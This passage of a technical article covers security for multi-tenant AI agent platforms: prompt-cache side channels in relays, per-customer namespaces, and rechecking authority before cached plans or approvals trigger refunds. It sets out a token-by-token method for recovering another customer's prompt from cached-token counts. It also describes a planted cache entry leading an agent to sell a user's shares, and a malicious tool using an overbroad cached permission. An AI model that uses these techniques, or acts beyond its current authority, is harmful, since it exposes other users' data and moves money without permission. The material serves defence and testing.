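If a relay split 5,000 customers evenly among 1,000 workspaces, two randomly chosen customers would have about a 1 in 1,250 chance of sharing a cache. But each customer would still share one with four others, and a customer who saw a hit from someone else's request could narrow the source to four companies instead of 4,999. The relay also has to keep each customer in the same workspace, because if it picks one at random for each request, all 5,000 will eventually share caches with one another.

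### Recovering text that the attacker doesn't have

So far, Bob has only checked text he already has. Recovering unknown text is harder, but a precise token count can make it possible. Suppose Bob knows the opening of Alice's prompt and wants the next word. He sends the opening several times, each time with a different candidate word at the end. The right word makes the match one token longer. He adds that word to the opening and repeats the process to find the next one.

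If Bob guesses one position at a time, he needs at most $8 \times 4 = 32$ guesses for eight words with four candidates each, while testing whole sequences could take $4^8 = 65{,}536$.

Sun and colleagues did this through a commercial relay, using a secret they had planted in a second account. The candidates for the first word were "genius", "bone", "picnic" and "kitchen". The cached-token count was 1,127 for "bone" and 1,126 for each of the other three. The program identified all eight words correctly.

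Every guess creates its own cache entry, so if Bob tries "picnic" twice, the second request may hit the entry from the first. The researchers therefore tried each candidate only once on Alice's text and compared the result with the same candidate on a similar text that she had never sent. They also repeated the procedure without Alice's request, and the right word's advantage disappeared. With these controls, the 32 guesses took 258 requests.

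Several conditions have to hold for this to work:

- The provider must report small differences. In a simulation with 192 unknown words, exact counts identified all of them, but counts rounded down to multiples of eight identified only 16 or 17. Of 11 Grok models on one relay, only one consistently reported single-token steps.
- Bob must be able to distinguish Alice's entries from those that his own guesses create.
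- The entry must stay in the cache, and Bob's requests must keep reaching it. Two runs with eight candidates per position had to stop because one request in each missed the cache.
- The right word must be among the candidates. This is plausible for a password made from a public word list, and much less so for ordinary prose.
- Bob must be able to send enough requests. With 2,048 candidates at each of eight positions and all the controls, the experiment would need 98,370. An attacker who accepted more errors could use fewer.

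The researchers found no commercial service on which they could reliably extract arbitrary text, so confirming a known text is the more immediate danger. But the conditions that prevented reliable extraction are not security controls, and a provider could remove one by accident, for example by making its token counts more precise.

OpenAI's newer models, for example, report the exact number of cached tokens, where older ones rounded down to a multiple of 128. But they store cache entries only up to certain breakpoints, typically the end of a message. Guessing one more word correctly within a message shouldn't raise the count, so Bob would have to guess the whole message. This protects a long contract better than it protects a reply that says only "Approved", which is easier to guess.

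### Keeping customers apart

The most dependable remedy is a separate provider domain for each customer, because the provider documents and enforces that boundary. Customers can also bring their own provider keys, as long as those keys belong to separate domains. The operator then has to turn off any fallback to a shared credential, because one failed request could otherwise send a customer's prompt into the shared cache.

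A relay with too many customers needs a namespace instead. Sun and colleagues compute one for each customer $d$:

$$n_d = \text{Trunc}_{128}\big(\text{HMAC}_K(\texttt{tenant/v1} \,\|\, \text{LP}(d, m, v, \varphi))\big)$$

HMAC is a hash that nobody can compute without the secret key $K$, so Bob can't work out Alice's value. LP puts each field's length in front of it, which prevents the joining errors described earlier. The fields are the authenticated customer, the model $m$, the provider or deployment $v$, and the policy version $\varphi$. The relay keeps 128 bits of the HMAC output.

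The relay must ignore any namespace that the customer sends. When Bob's request copied Alice's namespace, the two shared a cache again on every shared route where the field had any effect. LiteLLM's chat route dropped the field, so even customers who sent different values shared a cache.

The researchers tested their version with NewAPI and OpenAI. With a shared or forged value, Bob read Alice's entry in all three trials. With the relay's own value, he read it in none of the trials, and Alice could still reuse it every time. OpenAI described the field at the time as an aid to routing and did not promise the separation that the researchers measured.

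By November 2026, OpenAI had changed its documentation to recommend a different `prompt_cache_key` for each customer whose cache use should remain separate, even if their prompts begin identically, which it said "helps prevent cache-hit probing". This is closer to the namespace a relay needs, though "helps prevent" is weaker than the flat statement that organisations don't share caches. The field's effect also depends on the relay. OpenRouter documents using a customer's `prompt_cache_key` to choose a provider when the request has no session ID, so an operator shouldn't assume that a later hop will use the value to keep customers separate.

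A company that runs its own models can enforce the boundary between tenants itself. vLLM mixes a request field called `cache_salt` into the cache key for the first block of the prompt. Each later block's key depends on the one before, so requests with different salts share no cached blocks. The salt should be different for each tenant, unlike the server-wide random number that vLLM uses to guard against key collisions. Like any other identity field, the salt has to come from the authenticated request.

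### Splitting the prompt after its public part

Separating customers from the first token adds expense as well as delay. In a simulation, Sun and colleagues put public agent instructions in front of 3,000 real chatbot conversations, which produced 5,713 requests. Complete separation cost 2.29 to 3.14 times as much as an unprotected shared cache.

Starting the separation after the public instructions raised the modelled cost, based on typical prices, by only 1.7 to 2.5%, and no customer could reach another's private tokens. All customers shared the cache entry for the instructions, but a hit there reveals only that somebody uses a public tool. The cost estimate leaves out the effect of requests that the relay has to refuse when it can't guarantee separation.

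The operator has to judge whether text is public by where it came from. Approved instructions and tool definitions can go before the split. Retrieved documents, tool outputs, memories and anything specific to a user must go after it, even if they look harmless. The split also has to fall on a block boundary. If the cache uses 128-token blocks and the split falls inside one, the private tokens in that block can become shared.

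If the provider has no field for a namespace, the platform can put an identifier in the prompt. NVIDIA recommends a hard-to-guess session identifier, placed after the system prompt and before any private context, so that prompts from different sessions stop matching there. NVIDIA doesn't think the identifier has to be secret, but if a relay lets Bob write the whole prompt, he could include Alice's identifier if he learned it.

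The identifier can also distract the model. Sun and colleagues tested two versions of such an identifier on local models, and correct answers fell from 100 out of 100 to 79 with one and 85 with the other. There was no loss in a short trial with a commercial model. Putting the identifier in a field outside the prompt avoids the problem.

Hiding the token counts, rounding them or adding delays makes an attack slower, but Alice's entry remains within Bob's reach.

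### Running the test

An operator can run the four-request test with two of its own accounts, so it never has to probe a real customer's data:

1. Create two customers on the relay, and turn off retries and the relay's own answer cache.
2. Generate two random texts of equal length, well above the provider's minimum. About 2,000 tokens is enough for many models, but some need more than 4,000.
3. Fix the model and provider. For Anthropic, mark the text for caching.
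4. Send the four requests in order, and wait for each response before sending the next. Finish within the cache's lifetime, which can be as short as five minutes.
5. Record the cached input tokens, which OpenAI calls `cached_tokens` and Anthropic calls `cache_read_input_tokens`.
6. Repeat with new texts, since the old ones are now in the cache.

The result $[0, 0, 0, 0]$ often means that the relay removed the instruction to cache. Anthropic warns that when its coding agent runs through a gateway, what stays cached depends on how the gateway handles these instructions. For Claude models, the operator can also read the `anthropic-workspace-id` header on the provider's response. If two customers who should have separate workspaces get the same ID, they are sharing a workspace.

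The operator should then run the test on every route that customers can use, including fallbacks and streamed responses. The operator should also test a forged namespace by sending the first account's namespace value from the second account.

One negative result doesn't rule out cache sharing between users. Providers store entries on individual machines, so Bob's request may miss Alice's entry because it went to a different server. On one Sub2API service, only two of nine valid trials detected the sharing. At that rate, five trials would all fail to detect it 28% of the time, while 20 trials would all fail less than 1% of the time.

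## Does reusing a result authorise the action it supports?

Suppose Acme's platform has fixed every fault described so far. Its keys contain the right fields, no entry crosses from one customer to another, and a lookup for Mara returns a correct finding that she may read: "Order 1042 qualifies for a $73 refund." The agent then proposes to pay the refund. The cache hit does not authorise that payment, because the finding records only what an earlier run concluded about the order. Permission depends on who is allowed to do what at the time of payment.

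### Four propositions behind one refund

Wang (2026), in *Matoi*, describes a system that reuses an agent's analysis of what an action would do, such as which payments and messages it would trigger, but authorises each action afresh. The running example there is also a $73 refund. Wang separates four propositions that are easy to merge:

1. The request is unchanged. The agent proposes the same action with the same arguments, here a $73 refund on order 1042.
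2. The analysis still applies. The facts behind the finding, such as the order's price and return date, are the same.
3. The grant is valid. Mara's permission to propose refunds, and her delegation to the agent, are still in force.
4. This particular effect is still permitted. The payment fits the current limit and the remaining budget, and nobody has already made it.

A careful cache lookup can establish the first two. It can also cover part of the third, because the cache identity includes the requester's permissions at the time of the lookup. The fourth depends on the state of the business when the payment would happen, which may be long after the lookup.

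Wang writes the boundary on what an agent may do at time $t$ as

$$B_t = S \cap R_t \cap L$$

$S$ is the authority requested for the agent's task, $L$ is the authority originally granted, and $R_t$ is what current policy allows. An action must lie within all three. In Wang's example, the requested and granted ceilings are both $100 per refund, while current policy allows $80, so the effective ceiling is $80. If the policy limit falls to $40, the effective ceiling falls with it, and the $73 refund is no longer allowed. If the policy limit rises to $150, the effective ceiling rises only to $100, because a new policy doesn't widen an old grant. The cached finding is not one of the three terms, so even an accurate finding can't raise the ceiling.

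Refunds can also be subject to a shared budget as well as a ceiling on each refund. Two refunds of $73 each fit under a $100 ceiling, but together they exceed a shared budget of $100. Wang ran 60 trials in which two workers submitted such refunds at the same time. In every trial, the system paid one and refused the other.

### The same finding after four changes

| What has changed | What the platform may reuse | What it must check afresh | Outcome |
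| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The limit has fallen from $80 to $40 | The finding that the order qualifies for $73 | The current limit | No payment without higher authority |
| Acme has revoked Mara's role | The finding, for people who may still read it | Whether the requester has a valid grant | No payment for Mara |
| Cole triggers the refund | The finding, if it rests only on data Cole may read | Cole's own grant and limit | Depends on Cole's permissions |
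| Acme has already paid the refund | The record of the first payment | The payment ledger | No second payment |

When the limit falls, the customer is still owed $73, because that amount depends only on the order. The earlier answer, "Yes, $73 is within the $80 limit", became wrong because it combined a fact about the order with a fact about the policy. A platform that stores the two separately can keep the fact about the order however often the policy changes.

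Revoking Mara's role leaves the first two propositions true and makes the third false. If Acme reinstates her the next day, the finding is usable again, but the refund she proposed before losing the role should not go through without a new decision. Wang's first prototype compared only current values, so restoring a permission could make an old authorisation usable again. A later version prevents this by increasing an epoch number at every change of authority, including a reinstatement.

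When Cole triggers the refund, the platform has to look up Cole's grant, not Mara's, even though the order, amount and wording are the same. It also has to check that Cole may use the finding that the order qualifies. If the agent read the restricted fraud notes to reach that finding, the finding carries the notes' label, and Cole's request needs a new analysis based on data he may read.

The last case is the hardest to detect from the cache. Acme may record payments in a separate ledger without changing the order record. The order then stays at revision 7, so the finding passes its version check even though the money has gone, which only the ledger shows.

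The opposite mistake is to act on an outdated finding because the grant is still valid. If a correction to the order reduces the amount due to $50, refunding $73 is wrong even though Mara has permission to refund up to $80. The platform needs both a current finding and a current grant to issue a refund.

Even both together don't show that an action is sensible. Wang replayed attack plans from AgentDojo, a public set of test tasks for agents. One attack tried to send a phishing message to a user, Alice. The system blocked it in the seven tasks whose policies didn't list Alice as a recipient. It allowed the message in the other three because its rules covered destinations and sizes but not meaning. In a similar test with bank transfers, the system refused all 35 attempts, but every attempt tried to send money to the same unapproved account, so a list of approved recipients would also have blocked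 them all.

### Checking every action on every route

Complete mediation, a computer security rule from 1975, requires a system to check every access to every object for authority. The rule came with a warning that designers should be sceptical of proposals to save time by remembering the result of an authority check, and must systematically update any remembered result if authority changes.

A cached finding is a weaker basis for action than a cached authority check, because it doesn't record whether the user was allowed to act. When the agent looked up order 1042, the platform checked at most that Mara could read the order, and had not yet checked whether she could spend $73.

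Complete mediation also requires every route to the action to pass through the check. Wang tested this in eight configurations, with 45 trials each, using programs that changed documents, granted access to them and queued notifications. In three configurations, every route passed through a working check, and none of the 135 trials produced an unauthorised change. In another, the engineers' list of routes was supposedly complete but omitted a program that wrote directly to the database. The system classed all 45 trials as protected, yet they produced 45 unauthorised changes.

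At Acme, the missing route could be an old nightly job that reads a file of "qualifying" refunds and sends them straight to the payment provider, bypassing the agent's own checks. The safest place for the check is therefore the enforcement point closest to the payment, with the payment credential held only there.

### The gap between check and use

A check that was correct when the platform made it can be out of date by the time the action happens. Suppose the platform confirms at 2:00:00 that the limit is $80, Acme lowers it at 2:00:05, and the payment goes out at 2:00:10. Security engineers call this the gap between time of check and time of use.

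Caches and queues can stretch that gap from seconds to days. A cached plan might read "look up the order, refund the qualifying amount, notify the customer". Even if Mara had authority to refund when the agent first ran the plan last week, the agent should not treat the whole plan as approved when it reuses it. The security organisation OWASP calls a similar failure "Workflow Authorization Drift". In its example, an agent gets authorisation for a purchase, the user's spending limit falls, and the agent completes the purchase with the old authorisation.

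*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) addresses this with an authority epoch, a number that advances whenever the set of things an agent may do changes. In one example, a trading agent's order is authorised under epoch 41 and waits in a queue. New evidence then lowers the agent's trading limit, and the epoch advances to 42. A worker that compares epochs rejects the order, which then needs a new authorisation under epoch 42, whereas a worker that treats everything in the queue as approved would still place it. A system that watched only for policy edits would miss the lower limit, because nobody edited a policy.

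The queued order is hypothetical, but Shajari tested the mechanism with a simulated broker. The system authorised an order under epoch 1, and a change in conditions then reduced the agent's authority and advanced the epoch to 2. The gateway rejected the old order, and the broker received no calls. After an irrelevant change to a dashboard's theme, the epoch stayed the same and the order went through. Shajari presented the old order directly to a local gateway, so the test didn't cover a real queue or an outside broker.

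If a single epoch covers everything an agent may do, lowering one trading limit forces the system to reauthorise queued actions that have nothing to do with that limit. The epoch can also stay the same when an action is no longer permitted. Suppose an $8,000 order is within the agent's $10,000 limit but loses the compliance clearance it needs. The agent's general authority hasn't changed, so the epoch doesn't change either. Shajari proposes a second version number for such conditions, but the prototype doesn't include it.

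Nexilume Research tested what happens when permissions change while a run is paused. In *Nexus* (2026), an agent had to read a file on a user's computer and then write a new one. The researchers did six pairs of runs and interrupted the connection to the computer in each run. Once the read was queued, they removed the agent's file permissions in one run of each pair, confirmed them in the other, and then reconnected both.

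All six runs that kept their permissions finished. The six that lost them completed the read but stopped before creating the write command, and no output file appeared. The agent's program still held a copy of its original, full permissions, so the platform's fresh check stopped the write.

The read went ahead after the revocation because the platform had checked it before it entered the queue. That may be acceptable for reading one file. If the command were a refund, the platform would need to check it again as it left the queue.

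How much of the gap remains depends on where the last check happens. Shajari lists several arrangements, which for Acme would work like this:

| Last check | What can still go wrong |
| --- | --- |
| When the platform accepts the request | Any change while the refund waits |
| Just before the call to the payment provider | A change between the check and the provider's acceptance |
| By the provider, which refuses outdated epochs | A change that hasn't reached the provider |
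| In the same database transaction as the refund | Nothing, for an effect inside that database |

In the last row, the database reads the limit and records the refund in one indivisible step. Acme can do this if it refunds customers with store credit that it keeps in its own database. A refund to a bank card depends on an outside provider, so Acme usually has to settle for the second row.

Wang measured that remaining gap with a local server standing in for the provider. In 12 trials, the administrator revoked the agent's authority while a request was queued, and the system sent nothing. In 12 more, the revocation came just after the system had committed to sending the first of two actions. The first action went through in all 12, and the system refused the second. In a small trial with real comments on GitHub, when the revocation came after the first comment, that comment stayed and the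 second never appeared.

A late revocation can therefore leave a job half done, with the refund paid but the customer not notified. Blocking the notification doesn't reverse the refund, so Acme would need a separate, authorised action to recover the money.

The gap also affects actions that rely on a stored view of the screen. In another *Nexus* experiment, an agent saw a web page with option A selected and decided to press "Apply". Another program then switched the selection to B. In all four trials where the platform had recorded a newer snapshot of the page, it rejected the agent's action. In all four trials without a new snapshot, the action went through and applied B. For an agent that issues refunds, sending the order number and amount with the command, so that the enforcement point can check both, is safer than pressing "Approve" on whatever the page currently shows.

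### Whose authority does a cached plan use?

A cached plan can also go wrong when only the person triggering it has changed. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes a compiler that misused its own authority on a user's behalf. The compiler had permission to write files in its own directory so that it could save usage statistics, and that directory also held the company's billing file. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one of them named the billing file. The user had no right to change that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system allowed the write, which destroyed the billing data.

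An agent platform can become such a deputy. Suppose the platform holds one payment credential for all of Acme's staff, and the cache stores Mara's plan for order 1042, which ends by paying the refund. Acme doesn't let clerks like Cole issue refunds. Cole asks a similar question, the cache returns Mara's plan, and the platform runs it with its own credential. The payment provider accepts the valid credential and pays. Cole may not have intended to issue a refund, since the plan came from the cache.

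An attacker can do the same on purpose by planting a cache entry, as in the earlier case where a user's harmless question about market news led an agent to sell shares from that user's account. The agent acted with the victim's authority, so a check on the victim's permissions might well have passed, because people are usually allowed to sell their own shares. The platform also has to confirm that the current user asked for a sale.

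A stored plan should therefore contain steps and blanks to fill in, but no credentials, approvals or amounts from the earlier run. When Cole triggers the plan, the platform fills in the order number from his request, calculates the amount from current data, and attaches his identity to every call. The enforcement point then checks Cole's authority, even if the platform's credential could pay far more.

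### Retries and second payments

Reusing the result of an action is different from reusing a finding, because the result describes something that has already happened. Suppose a customer returns two identical jackets from order 1042, a week apart, each for a $73 refund. The two refund calls have the same arguments, so a tool-result cache that had stored the first response would return it for the second call, and the second refund would never be paid. This is why the earlier rule forbids storing the results of calls that change things.

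Without a stored response, a retry can cause the opposite error. Suppose the provider pays the first refund but its reply gets lost. The agent sees a timeout and calls again, and the customer gets $146 for one jacket. The agent can't tell from the timeout whether the provider paid or never received the request.

Wang treats an unknown outcome separately from success and refusal. If current policy forbids a refund, the system should deny it. If the system lacks the information to decide, it should ask for a review. If a request may already have gone out, the outcome is unknown, and the system should find out what happened before it sends anything else. Using a generic "try again" message for all three cases could lead to a second payment. In the GitHub trial, Wang's system lost the confirmation of a comment that GitHub had accepted. It found the comment by reading the page back and didn't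 post it again.

*Nexus* measured how different recovery methods handle this. A task had six steps, each of which changed something in an outside service. The researchers stopped the agent after the service had applied step three but before the platform had recorded it. They ran each method six times:

| Recovery method | Repeated effects in six runs |
| --- | --- |
| No record of completed steps | 18 |
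| Recorded steps, with a retry ordered by the caller | 6 |
| Recorded steps, with an automatic retry | 6 |
| Recorded steps, and a service that recognises repeats | 0 |

With records, the agent repeated only step three, whose completion had not been saved, instead of all three steps it had already done. Only the service could prevent that last repeat, because only the service had the information that step three had taken effect. Every run ended with the correct final output, so checking only the output would have revealed no fault in any of the four methods.

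### Idempotency keys

Services recognise repeated requests by an idempotency key, an identifier that the caller chooses for one intended action and sends again with every retry. When a payment service first receives a key, it records the key, makes the payment and stores the result. If the same key arrives again, the service returns the stored result without paying again.

An idempotency key looks like a cache key but identifies one intended action. A platform computes a cache key from a request's content, so requests with the same content share a key. The two jacket refunds have the same content but need different idempotency keys, and a retry of the first refund must reuse the key from the original call. The platform should therefore create the key when it decides to make a refund, save it before the first attempt, and never have the model generate a new one for a retry.

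The key must also belong to a particular caller. If Acme and Birch both use the key `refund-1042` and the payment service looks up only that text, it answers Birch's refund request with the response it stored for Acme's. Birch's customer receives nothing, and Birch sees the details of an Acme payment. Within Acme, a dishonest clerk who can predict a key could use it first for a one-cent refund. When Mara's agent later sends the real refund with that key, the service treats it as a repeat.

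*Nexus* applies such a binding to the reports that agents submit to charge for their work. A report must match the turn (one accepted request to the agent), the currency and the billing credential. While the work is pending, the platform treats an identical report as a repeat and rejects a different report that uses the same key. This protects the charge for the agent's work but doesn't stop the agent from repeating an outside action, which needs its own key at the service that performs it.

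For Acme's refunds, the payment service could store the authenticated tenant and principal with each key, along with a hash of the arguments. There are then three cases:

- The caller, key and arguments all match a stored entry. The service returns the stored result if the payment is complete, or reports that it is still in progress.
- The caller and key match but the arguments differ. The service rejects the request.
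- The caller and key match nothing. The service treats the request as a new action, which needs full authorisation.

The service should bind the key to a lasting identity, such as the tenant's account and the user's ID, rather than to the access token, which expires. If Mara's token changes between the first attempt and the retry, a key bound to the token no longer matches, and the service pays twice.

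Returning a stored result doesn't require permission to make a new payment, because no money moves. If Acme revokes Mara's role after the first attempt, the platform should still look up whether that payment went through, because the ledger has to be right. But it must not carry out the remaining steps of her plan under her revoked role.

Idempotency keys also can't catch every duplicate. If Mara and Cole each start a refund for the same jacket, their separate decisions have separate keys, so the payment service treats both refunds as valid new actions. Preventing the second payment requires a business rule, such as one refund per returned item, which the platform checks against the ledger as part of Wang's fourth proposition. That check and the payment record must be in the same transaction, or two requests that arrive together could both pass.

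### What the extra checks cost

Checking permission again doesn't remove the benefit of caching, because a platform that worked out every finding afresh would also have to authorise the payment. The size of the benefit depends on how much work the cache saves compared with the work of the check.

Suppose the model calls and searches that produce the finding take 2,000 milliseconds, the permission check takes 20, and the payment takes 300. In the tests described earlier, a permission filter similarly added about 20 milliseconds to each document search.

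| Method | Time |
| --- | --- |
| New finding, check, payment | 2,320 ms |
| Cached finding, check, payment | 320 ms |
| Cached finding, payment without a check | 300 ms |

Reusing the finding saves 2,000 milliseconds, and skipping the check as well saves only another 20. A check that only reads local memory takes far less time. In Shajari's benchmark, comparing two epochs took about 0.08 microseconds, and checking a request against a set of permissions took about 0.47. Those figures leave out network and database delays, which would account for most of the time in a real deployment.

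A cache does add one cost of its own, which is checking that the stored analysis still applies. Wang gives a condition for when reuse is worthwhile:

$$hA > V + \frac{P}{n}$$

Here $h$ is the share of requests that can reuse a stored analysis, $A$ is the time a new analysis takes, $V$ is the time it takes to check a stored one, and $P$ is the time it takes to fill the cache initially, spread over $n$ requests. If $A$ and $P$ are both 2,000 milliseconds, $V$ is 5 milliseconds and $n$ is 100, the right side is 25 milliseconds, so reuse saves time if $h$ is more than 1.25%.

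Wang's measurements show that reuse can bring little benefit when the analysis is quick. In the first experiment, reuse cut the number of analyses made during requests from 420 to 140. But the time within which 95% of requests finished fell only from 78.2 to 77.5 milliseconds, because starting programs, sending messages and saving records took nearly all of that time. In a later experiment, reusing accepted parts of an analysis cut the total work by 3.49% in JavaScript and 1.79% in Python, compared with checking every part again. Against an ordinary, well-protected cache, Wang's method showed no clear difference in 11 of 12 cases and was about 1% slower in the other.

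Reusing a stored analysis sometimes took more work than doing a new one. When a small task came with 4,096 pieces of unrelated data, checking the stored analysis meant reading all of them, and reuse took about 7% more work.

The savings were modest because these analyses were short calculations with no language model. None of the savings came from skipping permission checks. An agent that avoids several model calls could save much more. If a lookup takes 5 milliseconds and checking its cached copy takes 20, the platform should drop the cache rather than the permission check.

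Protecting against repeated actions can take longer than checking permissions. In *Nexus*, recording each completed step added an average of 0.93 seconds, or about 13%, to a run that otherwise took 7.26 seconds. That delay is easy to justify for refunds but would be wasted on order lookups, since reading an order twice does no harm.

Requiring a fresh check also makes payments depend on the permission service. If that service is down and Shajari's design can't confirm that the agent's authority is current, it denies the action. Acme's agent could still tell Mara that order 1042 qualifies for $73 if the platform can confirm that she may read the finding, but the refund would have to wait.

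## Can a permission decision or a human approval be cached?

Acme could avoid that wait by keeping the permission service's answers in a decision cache. If the service allowed Mara's refund at 2:00, the platform could reuse that "allow" at 2:03, even if the service was down by then.

The number of decisions is another reason to build a cache. *AgentBouncer*, which guards coding agents, made an average of 28,167 decisions during each software task. Fixed rules settled 96.69% of them. Sending every decision to a model would have taken about 25.5 hours and cost about $13 per task. With the rules but no cache, each task would have needed roughly 930 model calls and about 50 minutes of waiting. The cache cut this to 7.8 calls and 25 seconds.

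People are slower than models, and they get tired. A manager who faces forty similar refund requests in a morning may start approving them without reading. Removing true repeats would save time and might leave the manager more attention for the rest.

But a wrong hit does more damage here than in a cache of answers. If Cole gets a wrong cached answer that a $73 refund is within the limit, the enforcement point can still block the payment. If the enforcement point itself reuses a wrong "allow", the refund is paid.

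### Conditions for reusing a decision

Suppose version 13 of Acme's policy is in force, and any refund over $40 needs a manager's approval. Cole asks the agent to refund $73 for a jacket from order 1042, and Mara approves. The payment provider is down and rejects the call. When the agent proposes the refund again an hour later, the platform can reuse Mara's approval only if all of these conditions hold:

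| Condition | Wrong reuse it prevents |
| --- | --- |
| Same principal, agent and delegation | Another clerk's agent pays a refund that Mara approved for Cole |
| Same action | Approval to draft a refund lets the agent pay it |
| Same resource | The agent refunds order 1043 |
| Same material parameters | The agent refunds $730, or pays for a second jacket |
| Same policy version | Acme now requires two approvals, but the agent pays with one |
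| Relevant state unchanged | The agent pays although the fraud team has since flagged the order |
| Approver's authority still valid | The agent pays although Mara lost her manager's role twenty minutes ago |

A parameter is material if changing it could change the decision. The amount, the returned item and the receiving account are material, while a logging ID isn't.

The last condition has no equivalent for ordinary data such as a stored order record, which depends only on the reader's permissions. A stored approval depends on two people's permissions. Cole must still be allowed to request the refund, and Mara must still be allowed to approve it.

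### A ledger of approvals

Bindschaedler and colleagues describe a system that checks most of these conditions just before an irreversible action. They point out that a log entry such as "Alice approved" doesn't identify the item, the policy version or the steps that the approval covered. Their system therefore records each decision in an append-only ledger, together with the evidence the reviewer saw. A component called the adapter holds the credential for the action and acts only if there is a valid record. The agent must not have access to that credential, or it could skip the approval.

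The system may reuse an earlier decision if it passes three tests:

1. The policy version is the same.
2. The context is equivalent. The system converts the old and new contexts to a standard form, and the two forms must match exactly.
3. The earlier reviewer's credentials still meet the requirement. The system can accept a currently valid credential, accept a time-limited one that covers the moment of reuse, or check for revocation at that moment.

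If any test fails, a person decides.

On a cache hit, the system writes a new authorisation record rather than just pointing the adapter to the old approval. The record contains hashes of the current evidence and the item, the policy version, the old decision's place in the ledger and the result of the credential check. The adapter then checks this record as if a person had just made the decision. If Acme reused Mara's 10:00 approval at 11:00, an auditor could see both events and how the platform confirmed her role the second time.

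The new record must trace back to an original decision by a person or by an automation rule that the policy permits. A reused decision can't justify another reuse. Without this restriction, each reuse could extend the previous one, and small errors could build up. For example, the 11:00 request might match the 10:00 one under one version of the standard form, and a noon request might match the 11:00 one under the next version, even though the 10:00 and noon requests differ.

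The adapter checks the record against the policy version that the system fixed when the transaction began. If Acme switches from version 12 to version 13 while a refund waits for approval, the record still matches version 12, so Acme could pay a refund that exceeds the new limit. Fixing the version makes the decision easy to audit, but Acme would also have to check the current limit at the moment of payment.

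### Results from 271,035 traces

Bindschaedler and colleagues replayed past reviews from three public collections and let the cache reuse only earlier decisions. The translation data had no timestamps, so they used the order of the file. Every key included the policy version as well as the fields listed below. The last column of the table is the fourth divided by the third.

| Reviews | Other fields in the key | Reviews avoided | Disagreed with the recorded decision | Disagreement among avoided reviews |
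| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 33,056 code changes written by agents | Repository, test and analysis results, the change itself | 0.9% | 0.04% | About 4% |
| 236,532 machine translations | Source passage, language pair | 16.8% | 5.3% | About 32% |
| 1,447 writing sessions with suggestions | Preceding text, prompt template | 72.0% | 27.6% | About 38% |

Because the code key contains the whole change, it rarely matches, but when it does, the reused decision is usually the one the reviewer made. Caching decisions under this key would have saved about 300 of 33,056 reviews.

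The other two keys omit the text that the reviewer judged. The translation key contains the source passage but not the machine's draft, and the writing key contains the preceding text but not the suggestion. A reviewer who accepted one draft may have good reason to correct another draft of the same passage. The omission probably explains part of the disagreement, though reviewers also have different tastes. According to the paper, a hit is safe only if the key contains every input that matters to the decision, or another check covers what the key omits.

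A disagreement isn't necessarily an error, because the recorded decision may have been the worse one. The figure for avoided reviews is also an upper estimate, because none of the collections recorded reviewers' credentials. The researchers could measure how often a context recurred, but not how often the reviewer still had authority. When they assigned invented credentials, a quarter of them invalid, the check blocked every invalid one. This confirms that the code works but doesn't show how often real reviewers lose their authority.

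They also tried rules that skip review for a whole class of cases. A rule for documentation-only changes raised the share of code reviews avoided to 8.5%, while disagreement stayed at about 0.1%. A rule for short, low-risk translations raised the share of translation reviews avoided to 25%, but disagreement doubled to 10.6%. About 63% of the extra reviews it skipped would have ended differently. The rule checked length, structure and approved terms, but not whether the translation read well. The ledger showed which rule had caused the extra disagreements, so an operator could have switched it off.

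### Reuse within one run

Like those rules, *AgentBouncer* can extend a decision to cases that nobody has reviewed. When its model allows an access, it can also allow the same kind of access to everything under a parent folder. For example, if a test program writes one temporary file, the model may allow writing anywhere in that test's temporary folder, because the program will probably write more files. An earlier refusal for a particular file still takes precedence.

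The model can extend a permission to too large a folder. In one test, it allowed a harmless search command to read a file about the computer's processors and extended the permission to `/sys`, a large folder of system information. A malicious tool later read a different setting in `/sys`, and the cache allowed it without a new check by the model. The harm was slight because the setting only gave the amount of memory reserved for crash recovery. The model had also allowed the same access in other tests when it checked the request directly. Of 340 attacks, 36 succeeded, 2 of them because of the cache.

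Confining the cache to one run keeps the user's task fixed, but files can still change during the run. If the model allows a script to run and an attacker then overwrites it, the cache allows the new version too. The system still checks the files and network addresses the altered script tries to reach. Adding a hash of the script's contents to the key would stop the cache from allowing the altered script, because it would have a different key.

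### Decisions tied to policy and state

Fatmi (2026), in *Faramesh*, describes a gate that permits, denies or defers each action an agent proposes. The decision $d$ depends on the action $A$, the policy $P$ and the state of the system $S$:

$$d = \text{Eval}(A, P, S)$$

The gate may reuse a decision only while the policy version and the relevant state stay the same. If an action needs a person's approval, the gate defers it. Once the person approves, the approval becomes part of $S$ and the gate evaluates the action again. If Mara approves the refund just after Acme bans refunds to that customer, the gate can still refuse. A permit may also expire or allow only one use, and an operator can revoke it before the agent uses it.

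The hard part is choosing which state is relevant. Suppose Acme's agents share a daily refund budget of $500. If the remaining budget counts as relevant, every refund invalidates all the stored permits for other refunds. Otherwise, agents that reuse permits can overspend the budget. It would be simpler to store only the part of the decision that doesn't depend on the budget and check the budget at each refund.

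Whether an approval can be reused safely also depends on which parts of the action are hashed. Fatmi's request format has an actor field, but the worked example hashes only the tool, recipient, subject and message of an email. A developer who copied the example would give identical emails from Mara and Cole the same hash. In a stress test, 500 requests waited on one deferred action, and a single approval resolved them all. This is correct for copies of one request, but if the hash omitted the actor, the approval would also release other people's identical requests.

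### Kubernetes and API Gateway

Conventional systems have cached permission decisions for years, usually with a time limit. Kubernetes, which runs software across groups of machines, can use an outside service to decide whether to allow a request. By default, Kubernetes caches an "allow" for five minutes and a "deny" for 30 seconds, according to Kubernetes' *Authorization*.

An administrator can turn off either cache with its own on/off switch in the configuration file. Setting a time limit to zero in that file restores the default, so someone who enters 0 to stop caching "allow" decisions will have them cached for five minutes.

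Kubernetes bases this decision on factors such as the user, the user's groups, the operation and the resource, and leaves the detailed contents of the request to a later stage. Acme could make the same split by caching "Mara may issue refunds" for a short time and checking the refund amount, here $73, on every request. Kubernetes' *package authorizer* (2025) also provides a cache that keeps decisions only while the server handles a single request.

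Amazon's API Gateway, which sits in front of a company's web services, can call a function known as an authoriser to decide what a caller may do. By default, the gateway caches that decision for 300 seconds. The *authorizerResultTtlInSeconds* setting can extend this to a maximum of an hour, and setting it to zero turns the cache off.

AWS's *Use API Gateway Lambda authorizers* describes two types of authoriser. The first uses the header that carries the caller's token as its cache key. The second, which AWS recommends, can combine several fields in its key. If any of these fields is missing from a request, the gateway rejects the request without calling the authoriser.

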